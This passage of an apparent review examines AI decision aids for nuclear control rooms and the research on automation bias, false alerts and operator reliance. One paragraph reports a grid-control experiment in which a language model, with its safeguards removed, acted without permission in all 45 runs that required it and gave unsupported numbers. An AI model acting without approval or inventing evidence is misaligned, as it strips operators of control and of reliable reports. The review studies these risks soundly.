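*NuHF-Claw* adds an estimate of how much strain the operators are under. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) designed the system at Tsinghua University for digital control rooms, where an operator may have to click through several screens to reach one valve.

A neural network trained to recognise known events diagnoses the event from 33 plant measurements. Another program finds the relevant procedure and works out the clicks needed to carry it out. A simulated operator then performs those clicks, which gives an estimate of how long a real person would need. A language model separately estimates the chance of a mistake from conditions such as task complexity.

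The time estimate becomes a probability of running out of time. The researchers assume that the time needed follows a lognormal distribution with a shape parameter of 0.28. If the median time is 10 minutes and the crew has 15, the probability that the task takes too long is:

P(time needed > 15) = 1 − Φ(ln(15/10) / 0.28) ≈ 7%

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the simulated operator is two minutes too fast and the true median is 12 minutes, the probability rises to about 21%, triple the estimate from the simulation.

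The last part of NuHF-Claw combines these estimates and limits what the software may do. The software may help the operator move between screens when the risk is low, but when the risk is high it may only make suggestions, which the operator has to approve. This keeps the decision with a person, but it requires careful approval just when NuHF-Claw's own estimate shows that the operator is overloaded.

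The estimates may also arrive late in a fast disturbance, because the language model's risk calculation takes up to 150 seconds. NuHF-Claw predicts the strain of a simulated operator rather than measuring that of the actual one, and the researchers leave eye tracking and brain measurements to future work.

Researchers tested NuHF-Claw on a full-scale simulator of a gas-cooled reactor. The neural network correctly identified the loss of an electrical connection. The predicted workload was much higher for one operator than for the other two, and the researchers say these predictions matched questionnaires and recorded mouse movements.

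The participants were graduate students, not licensed operators. The paper gives their number as three in one place and six in another. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study of the procedure-mapping program, reports six students with the same session lengths and the same three hours of data, so the two papers may describe the same sessions. The test used the students' data to check the predictions but didn't measure whether NuHF-Claw's advice helped anyone. The NuHF-Claw paper reports no case in which the system's risk limits stopped an unsafe recommendation.

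### A display for choosing an abnormal procedure

During a disturbance, a crew needs to know which abnormal procedure to enter, and a chat window may be a poor way to tell them. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a screen designed for this decision. The paper doesn't describe a language model, though one could supply some of the screen's text.

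The screen shows the most likely abnormal state and its procedure number in a yellow panel. Beside the diagnosis, it shows the time left before a reactor trip, the plant systems that contributed most to the diagnosis, and whether the plant meets each of the procedure's entry conditions. If the software suspects a faulty sensor, the screen shows that too. An operator can select any of these items to see the current values and their trends.

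The entry conditions are especially useful because they don't depend on the diagnosis. If the AI diagnoses a leak but the plant meets only one of the four conditions for the leak procedure, the crew has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. The check is weaker if the diagnosis and the conditions both rely on the same bad sensor, which is why the sensor warning matters.

Cho and Lee argue for giving operators several possible diagnoses instead of one. On their screen, though, the alternatives and their confidence levels appear only after the operator selects the top result. A busy crew may never select it, and would then see only one diagnosis. Showing the first two or three together would take a little more space but make the uncertainty harder to miss. Cho and Lee haven't yet tested the module's design with operators.

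### Failures specific to language models

A language model can invent the evidence for its answer as well as the answer. The clearest recent measurement comes from an electricity-grid control system described in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), in which ordinary software filled in every number from the results of the grid calculations. When the researchers removed this software and the system's other controls, the calculations supported the numbers in only 39.2% of the model's answers. An unsupported number may still be correct, but an operator would have to look it up to know.

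In the same experiment, with the controls removed, the model acted without permission in all 45 runs that required it. A plant therefore shouldn't rely on the language model to seek approval. Separate software should block the action until it receives approval, preferably through a button, because a model that processes typed replies could treat "fine, but wait" as a yes.

Wrong answers are also harder to spot when they are fluent. A conventional program that misreads a sensor may display an impossible value or an error code, which looks wrong. A language model can turn the same bad reading into a clear explanation with a cause, a mechanism and a recommended repair. People can give such advice too much weight, so clear writing may add to the harm.

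Language models also tend to agree with a view the user has already expressed. At Three Mile Island, the shift supervisor thought the drain pipe was hot because the relief valve had only just opened. If he had asked a language model whether that could explain 285°F, it might have replied that a pipe does take time to cool. That is true, but it would have strengthened his mistake. If he had asked it to list every possible cause, it would have been more likely to mention a stuck valve. The tests of the KAERI agents, PRO-AID and NuHF-Claw didn't measure this tendency. A simple test would give the model the same plant data with a correct suggestion from the user, a wrong suggestion and no suggestion, and count how often the diagnosis changes.

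A tool's confidence figures need to be tested separately. If it gives 100 diagnoses a confidence of 90%, about 90 of them should be right. A language model can write "90% confident" without having calculated anything, and the number may only reflect how people usually phrase such statements. The studies of these nuclear prototypes don't report whether stated confidence matched actual accuracy, so a crew would have no basis for acting on a diagnosis marked 90% and ignoring one marked 60%.

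A language model can also give different answers to the same input. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory list this among the known weaknesses of language models, along with hallucination and the difficulty of seeing how a model reached its answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. Han and colleagues set it to zero to make the output repeatable, while Cha and colleagues used 0.3. In Cha's study, some runs succeeded and others failed, although all began from the same simulator state.

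Repeatable answers help investigators after an event, but a model with its temperature setting at zero can give the same wrong diagnosis every time. Its answer may also change when someone rewords the prompt or the supplier updates the model, so a plant would have to repeat its tests after either change.

### What the tests measured

None of these studies reports a test in which licensed operators used the tool.

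| Study | Data | People | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Simulator, 20 runs | Someone to create the fault and approve the plan | Whether the agent followed its workflow |
| Cha and colleagues | Simulator, 100 runs per design | None reported | Completion of a restart procedure |
| Kim and colleagues | Three constructed cases | None reported | Whether the checks responded as designed |
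| Dave and colleagues | Real sodium loop, one artificial sensor fault | Facility staff, who added the fault | PRO-AID's diagnosis; a few unscored explanations |
| Xiao and colleagues | Simulator | Three or six graduate students | Predicted workload and task time |
| Cho and Lee | None | None | Nothing yet; a design only |

Even a reliable accuracy figure for the model wouldn't be enough to predict how well a crew would perform with it. Suppose a model diagnoses 90% of faults correctly, a crew without help diagnoses 80%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%. In the remaining 26%, exactly one of them is right, and the result depends on which diagnosis the crew adopts.

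A crew that always picked the right diagnosis when its own and the model's differed would reach 98%. Always following the model would give 90%, and trusting it only when it was wrong would give 72%, which is worse than working alone. To find out where a real crew falls in this range, researchers would have to test licensed operators on the same simulated faults with and without the model, including some that it misdiagnoses.

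## How people respond to false, missing and wrong alerts

A crew working with a fallible AI tool does best when it accepts the tool's correct output and rejects the rest. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have measured how well people do this, mostly with students and pilots in simulated cockpits. Few of the experiments used what would now count as AI, but the participants faced the same errors that a monitoring tool can make: false alerts, missed faults and wrong advice.

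### Compliance and reliance

The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer divided trust in an alert system into two kinds of behaviour, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting on an alert, and reliance means treating the absence of one as a sign that all is well. An analyst who investigates every flag is complying, and one who checks a pump's readings only after the program flags them is relying.

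In principle, a false alert should make people doubt the next alert, so they respond more slowly or not at all. A missed fault should make them doubt that no alert means no fault, so they check the instruments themselves and have less attention for other work.

When faults are rare, people see far more false alerts than missed faults. At the hypothetical monitoring centre with 500 machines, a false alert comes every other day but a missed fault only about once in ten months. On any one check, the absence of an alert is correct more than 99.99% of the time. That would be true even if the program were switched off, because hardly any machines are failing on a given day. The analysts will soon learn to doubt the alerts, but they will learn almost nothing about whether a machine without an alert is sound.

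Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested Meyer's distinction on pilots who flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched four gauges with the help of an audible alert. Only reliance fell when the aid missed more faults, but both reliance and compliance seemed to fall when it raised more false alerts. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked pilots' eyes in a similar task and found that frequent false alerts drew their attention towards the gauges and away from their other work. The evidence from these early studies was thin because the aids typically made only two or three errors of a given kind.

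Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a stronger test with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge designed to be hard to read. The gauge showed a fault in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group worked without an aid, and another had an aid that was always right. The other two groups had aids that were right 60% of the time. One aid's 32 errors were all false alerts, and the other's 32 were all missed faults. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

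| | No aid | Aid always right | Aid prone to false alerts | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that were real | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Faults with no alert | – | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Ability to tell faults from normal readings (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time when a correct alert sounded | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

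The measure d′ is zero for someone who is guessing and rises as a person gets better at telling faults from normal readings. The students whose aid raised false alerts scored clearly lower on it than those with no aid. They took four times as long to respond to a correct alert as the group with the perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first, but they still accepted 35% of the false alerts. Students with the other imperfect aid caught 95% of the faults it missed.

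False alerts also weakened reliance. In trials with no fault and no alert, students in the false-alert group controlled the ball worse than those with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were watching the gauge even though their aid had never missed a fault. Missed faults didn't weaken compliance, as students still responded at once when the miss-prone aid sounded.

Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. A false alert interrupts people and is obvious as soon as they look at the gauge, whereas they may never notice a missed fault. People may then conclude that the aid is bad overall, without distinguishing its false alerts from its misses. They may also look at the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alert faster. With only about eight students in a group, the experiment can't show which explanation is right or measure the effects precisely.

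This means that every false alert from a monitoring tool does harm beyond the time someone spends investigating it. If the tool has been wrong so often that a control-room crew starts checking the pump display during quiet periods, it is creating the work it was supposed to remove.

### The cry-wolf effect

People respond less to alerts after many false ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that most students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. They answered about half when half were real and about three-quarters when three-quarters were.

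Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real works badly. If 75% of alarms are real and a person answers 75% of them at random, the person makes the right choice in 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of cases. Answering every alarm would be right 75% of the time. At the monitoring centre, where about 6% of flags are correct, an analyst who behaved this way would investigate, on average, fewer than one of the year's 11 correct flags. Real analysts would do better because they can look at the readings before deciding.

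Being able to check an alert against other information probably has a large effect on how people respond to false ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined records from five US control centres, where about 45% of the warnings of a possible collision were false. Controllers left more warnings unanswered at the centres with more false ones, but there was no sign that they ignored real conflicts or responded to them late. They could see the aircraft on their own screens and had often changed a flight path before the warning came.

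This is better evidence about professionals than any student experiment, and it suggests that experienced people can cope with many false alerts if they can check each one quickly and independently. A nuclear crew can check an ordinary alarm this way, but not a trend flag whose expected value is missing from their display. They would have to judge that flag mostly by the tool's track record, as the students in the alarm experiment had to.

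### The 70% figure

An often-quoted rule puts the point where an imperfect aid stops being useful at about 70% reliability. It comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, a review that drew 35 results from 20 studies. For each result, they compared people's performance with and without the aid, and related the difference to the aid's reliability, meaning the share of cases in which it was right. They then fitted a straight line:

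benefit = a + b × reliability

The benefit is zero where reliability equals −a/b. In an invented example, the fitted line gives a 20% improvement at 90% reliability and a 10% loss at 60%. Performance therefore rises by one point for each point of reliability, and the line crosses zero at 70%, roughly where the line in the review did.

People could have ignored aids that were less than 70% reliable, but they did worse with them than with no aid. The review found that reliability affected performance more when people were busy, which suggests that they kept using a poor aid to save effort for other tasks. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reaches a similar conclusion and puts the threshold at around 75%. It also reports that people with a very reliable aid that outperforms them do better than they would alone, but not as well as if they had always followed the aid.

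The figure is an average over different tasks, and the kind of error matters as well as how many errors there are. Both imperfect aids in the 2006 experiment were right 60% of the time, but only the one prone to false alerts left students clearly worse at detecting faults than with no aid.

A plant can't use 70% as a design target, because reliability in this sense depends on how common faults are. In a laboratory where half of the cases are faults, an aid that detects 70% of faults and wrongly flags 30% of normal cases will be right in 70% of its alerts. At the monitoring centre, the same aid would raise nearly 55,000 false alerts a year and about eight correct ones. A program that never raised an alert would easily meet the 70% target there, because almost all cases are normal.

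Requiring that 70% of flags be real would avoid that absurdity, but it would still be arbitrary. A more useful calculation compares costs. A flag is worth investigating when

precision × saving from catching the fault > cost of the investigation

If investigating a flag takes an hour and catching a fault early saves 100 hours of work, an engineer saves time on average by investigating any flag with a better than 1% chance of being right. In the control room, this calculation also has to include how much false alerts slow the crew's response to later ones.

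### Missing an event and following a wrong instruction

The aids in the drone and gauge experiments only signaled that something was wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied aids that also recommended what to do. They used the term automation bias for two kinds of error people made with these aids. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid didn't report it, and a commission error is following wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it.

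*Automation*, Skitka's late-1990s report to NASA, describes five studies. In the first, 80 students each spent a little over an hour on a simplified flying task. They kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and named the button to press. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges never were.

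Students missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%) without the aid and 2.44 (41%) with it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six. They made these errors even though they underestimated how often the aid announced events. Their average estimate was about 81%, and the true figure was 94%.

The aid still improved the total score, from about 84 correct responses to 89. Students with it gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that it handled properly and lost about six on the 12 that it didn't. That is a net benefit if every event matters equally. If mistakes on the 12 counted twice as much as mistakes on the others, the students would have done slightly better without the aid. In a plant, the faults that software fails to recognise could easily include the most serious ones.

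Pilots make these errors too. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a simulation by Mosier and colleagues in which an electronic checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using this checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. In a later study by Mosier's group, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

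A second person did not help either in Skitka's next experiment, in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between pairs and individuals. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. A nuclear crew has clearer roles and practises together, but its members also have other duties, particularly during a disturbance.

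### The nuclear scenario

People might follow a computer's wrong advice because they never look at the gauges, or because they look but give the gauges less weight than the computer. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave other students written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant. Each scenario showed the gauge readings and the computer's advice side by side and stated how often each was correct.

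The 61 students in the nuclear version imagined they were shift supervisors. For half of them, a computer reported that the core was overheating and recommended an emergency shutdown, while the gauges for core temperature and coolant flow looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the problem and the computer reported that all was well. The students then chose whether to shut down the reactor. Across conditions, the computer and the gauges were each correct either 80% or 90% of the time, and failing to shut down an overheating reactor either could or could not release radioactivity that would harm people nearby.

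Skitka scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.04, so the students had no general preference for the computer. They did prefer to act, and followed the source calling for a shutdown about 68% of the time when it was the computer (average +0.36) and 69% when it was the gauges (average −0.38). They leaned further towards shutdown when an overheating core could harm the public. They also gave more weight to the more reliable source.

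Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from a failure to check other information, because the bias towards the computer disappeared when people had all the information in front of them. This suggests that designers could reduce these errors by putting the relevant gauge reading next to the advice. But the task was much easier than it would be in a control room, because the students were not short of time and knew exactly how reliable each source was. A crew would rarely have a reliability figure for an AI tool's diagnosis of an unusual fault.

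The preference for action is a separate risk. In the scenario, students who shut down a healthy reactor would have cut off electricity but done no other harm. In a real disturbance, the suggested action may itself be dangerous. The crew at Three Mile Island also preferred to act, and they reduced the emergency cooling.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people don't consult evidence that contradicts the machine, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Skitka's scenarios point to the weak form. Medical evidence suggests that the strong form, or something close to it, also exists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read breast X-rays with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the evidence against it was in the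 image they were looking at. Very experienced readers rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

A gauge reading is easier to interpret than a mammogram, so showing it next to the advice should help more in a control room than in mammography. It would help less with a diagnosis that depends on the pattern of 30 readings, because the operator would also have to interpret the pattern.

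### Wrong advice and absent advice

In Skitka's studies, people had reason to expect both kinds of failure. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) examined an aid's first failure after a run of correct advice. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control task. While the aid worked, it made them faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. Then, without warning, it gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

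Losing the aid and receiving wrong advice from it both slowed participants, reduced their accuracy and increased their workload. Accuracy fell somewhat when participants lost the aid, but far more when its advice was wrong. Wrong advice may do more harm because it can lead people to believe the diagnosis is finished, whereas people who lose the aid know they have to make it themselves.

Both this result and the gauge experiment suggest that an unwanted message is worse than silence, but for opposite reasons. Frequent false alerts make people distrust the tool, while a single wrong diagnosis after a long run of right ones does harm because people still trust it. A more accurate diagnostic tool would reduce the first problem but could make the second one worse. Wickens (2021), in a talk for NASA titled *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this to a tree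 that falls harder the higher it grows.

The harm from wrong advice is another reason to let a diagnostic tool report a fault as unknown instead of naming the nearest match. Even then, the crew may be slower than one that never had the tool, so they need enough practice diagnosing faults without it.

Automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the person's own analysis, according to Jovchevski and colleagues' account of the research. By that reasoning, "bearing temperature is 6°C above its expected value" is a safer message than "stop pump 2", at least when there is time to think.

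*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 people who ran a formaldehyde plant in a simulated control room, with or without an AI system that detected abnormal conditions and recommended specific responses. The system improved performance and reduced workload, but the researchers warn that it may encourage over-reliance. The paper is inconsistent about the system's effect on situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. It reports an increase in the abstract but warns of a possible decrease in the introduction.

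Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used the same simulated plant in an experiment with 92 participants, mainly master's students in chemical engineering. One group had the standard alarms, a second had fewer and better-chosen alarms, a third also had its procedures on screen, and a fourth had all of these improvements plus AI advice. This design separates the effect of AI from that of the other improvements. For example, comparing the first two groups can show how much improving the alarms helps without AI.

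Each group faced three failures. In the hardest, a loss of cooling with an alarm flood, the goal was to keep the reactor from shutting down or overheating for 18 minutes. The researchers looked in the plant's own records for predictors of an operator's success, such as response times and the number of procedures the operator opened. A plant could collect such data without eye trackers, and might use them to notice that operators had stopped opening other displays before accepting the AI's advice.

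All three scenarios involved failures of plant equipment or its controls. They can test how much good advice helps during a disturbance, but measuring the harm from bad advice requires a scenario where the AI is wrong, as in the 2015 experiment.

### Training, accountability, confidence and explanations

Telling people to check the aid had little effect in Skitka's experiment with pairs. Researchers told some students only that they could verify its instructions, told others that they must, and taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. The table shows how many of the six wrong instructions students followed on average.

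| Training | Wrong instructions followed |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Taught about both kinds of error | 2.59 |

Teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual training, but they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The difference between "could" and "must" was not statistically significant, and the on-screen prompt made no difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which suggests that a warning label or a line in a procedure may not be enough in a plant.

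Experiencing an aid's failures seems to work better than being warned about them, though again only partly. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people on a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked more of the information behind its diagnoses, but still not everything they needed to. Seeing failures in training also didn't reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis later.

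The evidence that accountability reduces errors with automation is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues (1998) had earlier found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect, though pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Licensed operators are presumably more like these pilots than like students. They already answer personally for their actions, so requiring an extra signature on each AI recommendation may add paperwork without making them much more careful.

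Showing people how confident an aid is in its diagnosis has had some practical benefit. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 pilots on simulated flights in icing conditions. An aid diagnosed whether ice was forming on the wings or the tail, which require different responses. Pilots who saw a continuously updated estimate of the aid's confidence stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

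Knowing when to doubt a tool helps only people who can do better than the tool in those cases. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that confidence scores helped people decide when to follow an AI's prediction but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. A low score might keep a nuclear crew from accepting a wrong diagnosis, but they would still need the instruments and knowledge to find the right one. The score also has to be accurate, which nobody has yet shown for the language-model prototypes.

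*Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, describes ongoing experiments that colour-code language-model answers by confidence and measure people's trust, behaviour and eye movements. The experiments had produced no results to report when the review came out in June 2025.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explaining an AI's recommendation made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve the accuracy of the human and AI together. An explanation helps a person catch an error only if it contains something they can check. For a pump bearing, a list of three sensor readings that contradict the diagnosis would be more useful than a fluent paragraph supporting it.

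A more demanding approach is to make people think before they see or accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reduced over-reliance this way compared with simple explanations, but participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly propose software for high-stakes work that prompts people to reflect on a decision or presents reasons to doubt the advice. In a control room, such prompts would have to appear rarely and at the right moment, because an operator who has to answer a question before every step will soon answer it without thinking.

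### What carries over to a control room

In these experiments, Dixon's students faced a fault every minute on average, and Skitka's had to deal with an event about every 40 seconds. At the monitoring centre, a given machine has a fault, detectable or not, about once in 42 years. The participants could therefore learn how an aid behaved within an hour, whereas an operator might use one for years without seeing how it performs during a serious fault.

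An operator who has watched a tool give correct advice for two years will probably have a much stronger habit of accepting it than someone who has seen a few correct trials in a laboratory, so the experiments may understate the harm from a first wrong diagnosis. They may also overstate the cry-wolf effect for tools that raise only a few flags a month, because participants had no time to forget one false alert before the next.

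Most participants were students, who had little knowledge of the process and nothing to lose from a mistake. Licensed operators know the plant, follow written procedures and practise checking one another's work, but this expertise may not remove the problem. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that both novices and experts become complacent when several tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even in medical tasks where people had nothing else to do, so an engineer with a week to consider a flag may also accept a wrong diagnosis.

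Operators' stated trust in a tool is often only weakly related to how much they depend on it, according to slides from a 2021 presentation published by the National Academies. An operator may call a tool unreliable in a questionnaire and still follow it when busy, much as Skitka's students underestimated their aid and followed most of its wrong instructions.

Direct evidence on language models in nuclear work is even scarcer. Yamani and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on trust in automation and AI and concluded that nobody had yet studied how the risks of running a nuclear plant affect trust in a language model. They were extending their experiments to compare university students with the laboratory's employees, which should show how much technical background changes people's behaviour. However, laboratory employees are not necessarily licensed operators, and studies on nuclear simulators are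 closer to a real crew's working conditions.

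## What experiments on simulated nuclear plants have found

Researchers have tested automation on nuclear simulators with students and licensed crews. Most of these experiments concern automated procedures or alarm displays, not AI flags, but they give some idea of how often people catch a wrong output and what they overlook while the automation is working.

### Acting after approval and acting unless stopped

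Watkins and colleagues report two experiments with students who had never operated a nuclear control system. Each student played one reactor operator, and researchers played the other two crew members from a script. The touchscreen panels imitated those of a control room, but the researchers had removed the physical model of the reactor so that every student saw the same events. A student's mistake therefore had no effect on the simulated plant.

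A separate screen led the student through the emergency procedure. At each step, the automation gave its own answer, for example, that a valve was shut.

In Experiment 6, 45 students signed up for two runs of 25 steps each. In one run, the automation waited for the student to approve or override each answer (operation by consent, Level 3 on the NUREG-0700 scale). In the other, it went ahead unless the student overrode it within a set time (operation by exception, Level 4).

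| | Acts after approval | Acts unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time, all tasks | 8.76 s | 7.31 s |
| Response time, checking steps | 6.07 s | 4.66 s |
| Response time, steps that moved a control | 8.63 s | 6.87 s |
| Time pressure, rated from 0 to 100 | 19 | 28 |
| Overall workload, rated from 0 to 100 | 22 | 25 (difference not significant) |

Students responded about 17% faster when the automation acted unless they stopped it, but they also felt more hurried. They rated their workload higher during the runs, and an electrical brain signal that tends to rise with mental effort was higher too. Watkins and colleagues suggest that students had to keep track of how much time they had left to override the automation. All the ratings were low, so nobody was close to being overloaded.

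The automation was wrong on two of the 25 steps, but the researchers measured performance only by response time, so it is unclear whether students saved a second and a half by working more efficiently or checking less. This is a good reason to keep timers out of an advisory display, because a suggestion that takes effect automatically hurries the person who is supposed to check it.

### Wrong outputs on six of 45 steps

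Experiment 7 measured accuracy as well as speed. The automation always needed approval from the 31 students who took part. The researchers kept the 25 emergency steps and added 20 that imitated load-following. In the added steps, the automation proposed a rate of power change, and the student had to accept rates below 50 megawatts a minute and reject higher ones.

The researchers told the students that the automation was highly reliable but not perfect. In each run it was wrong on six of the 45 steps, so it was right 87% of the time. The table compares the students' accuracy with the score a person would get by accepting every output, calculated from the number of wrong outputs.

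| Type of step | Steps | Wrong outputs | Score from always accepting | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 17 | 2 | 88% | 94% |
| Detection | 4 | 1 | 75% | 83% |
| Moving a control | 4 | 1 | 75% | 92% |
| Power change | 20 | 2 | 90% | 97% |

The students did better on every type of step than they would have by accepting every output, so they must have caught some of the wrong ones. Watkins and colleagues don't report what share of wrong outputs the students accepted, but the accuracy figures set an upper limit. Students made about 2.5 errors per run, so even if every error came from accepting a wrong output, they accepted no more than 41% of the six wrong outputs. The true share is probably lower, because some errors will have come from rejecting correct outputs.

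Skitka's students, by comparison, followed 65% of their aid's wrong instructions. The tasks differed in many ways, but probably one very important difference is that students in Experiment 7 were told at each checking step to find the relevant instrument and click on it, so they had the evidence in view when they judged the output. The result fits Skitka's conclusion that people follow wrong advice mainly because they don't look at other information.

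Detection had the lowest accuracy of the four tasks. Students had to watch one gauge for five minutes and notice when it crossed a threshold. Watkins and colleagues suggest that students may have done poorly because they relied too little on the automation. But if they had accepted every output, they would have scored 75%, less than the 83% they achieved. Relying on the automation more would have helped only if they had also known when not to rely on it.

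### Measuring dependence on the automation

Watkins and colleagues also calculated how much the students depended on the automation, which was 97% for power changes, 94% for checking, 74% for moving a control and 47% for detection. They say the reasons for this variation are unclear, but some of it comes from the formulas.

For checking and power changes, the formula adds the wrong outputs that students rejected to the correct ones they accepted. This equals accuracy, so the numbers match those in the table. A student who caught every error would count as 100% dependent on the automation. For detection and moving a control, the formula counts correct answers that students gave through the procedure screen but not those they gave directly on the panel. The 47% and the 97% therefore measure different things.

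The automation's timing probably lowered the detection figure further. The automation gave its answer ten seconds after the five-minute watch ended, so a student who had already seen the gauge change had no reason to wait. A monitoring tool, by contrast, is meant to report a change before anyone notices it.

Comparing detection steps between two runs is more informative, because the same formula applies to both. In one run, a blue box on the screen marked the exact instrument for each step, and in the other it marked a larger area that the student had to search. With the larger area, dependence in detection rose from 41% to 52%, while accuracy did not change significantly. This fits the earlier evidence that people rely on automation more when they have more to do.

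Before the test, the students filled in questionnaires about their attitude to automation. In the run with exact boxes, those who expected automation to perform very well rejected fewer of the unsafe power changes (a correlation of −0.47). In the other run the correlation was −0.22 and not significant. The researchers calculated about 180 correlations between attitudes and performance, so roughly nine would look significant by chance. The finding needs repeating before a plant uses such a questionnaire to decide who needs extra training.

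### The gauges in the background

Throughout each run, the students also had to watch 12 other gauges and tap the label of any that fell below 20%, which happened ten times. In Experiment 7 they caught only 58% of these drops, although they rated their overall workload at about 17 out of 100.

Such a low rating makes overload an unlikely explanation for the missed drops. Watkins and colleagues think the automation may make people less alert by leaving them too little to do. Students who were more accurate on the main steps also tended to catch more of the drops, which suggests they weren't sacrificing one task for the other. But every group used automation, so the experiment can't show that it caused the lapses.

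The result is evidence for automating detection, but not for using AI to do it, because an ordinary alarm set at 20% would have caught all ten drops.

It also raises a doubt about plans for one operator to supervise several small reactors. A crew that follows one unit's procedure with automated help may have time to watch another unit and still fail to do so.

### Computerised procedures and what operators notice

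A computer that finds the right readings for each step of an emergency procedure saves operators effort, but it may also leave them knowing less about the rest of the plant. In *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021) had 20 nuclear engineering students respond to a simulated rupture of a steam-generator tube, an accident in which radioactive water from the reactor leaks into the steam circuit. None of the students had operated a plant, but they had three hours of training and at least three practice runs.

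Each student then dealt with the accident in three ways: with a paper procedure, with an electronic copy that had links between pages, and with a computer-based procedure that also displayed the readings and systems needed for the current step. The researchers stopped the simulation at random moments and asked the students about the state of the plant.

The computer-based procedure reduced workload, but students answered fewer questions correctly. Their score for noticing important facts was 0.19 lower than with paper, or about 19 more wrong answers in every 100, and their score for predicting what would happen next was 0.18 lower. The electronic copy lowered the noticing score by 0.09 but did not significantly change the prediction score.

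Most of the loss therefore came when the computer started selecting the readings. This is probably because a person who searches the panels for one value sees others along the way, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

Placing the relevant gauge readings next to an AI tool's advice makes the advice easier to check, but the software chooses those readings, and the crew may look at fewer others. If the diagnosis is wrong, the most useful reading may be one the software left out. A display could reduce this risk by including a few readings that would be different if another diagnosis were correct.

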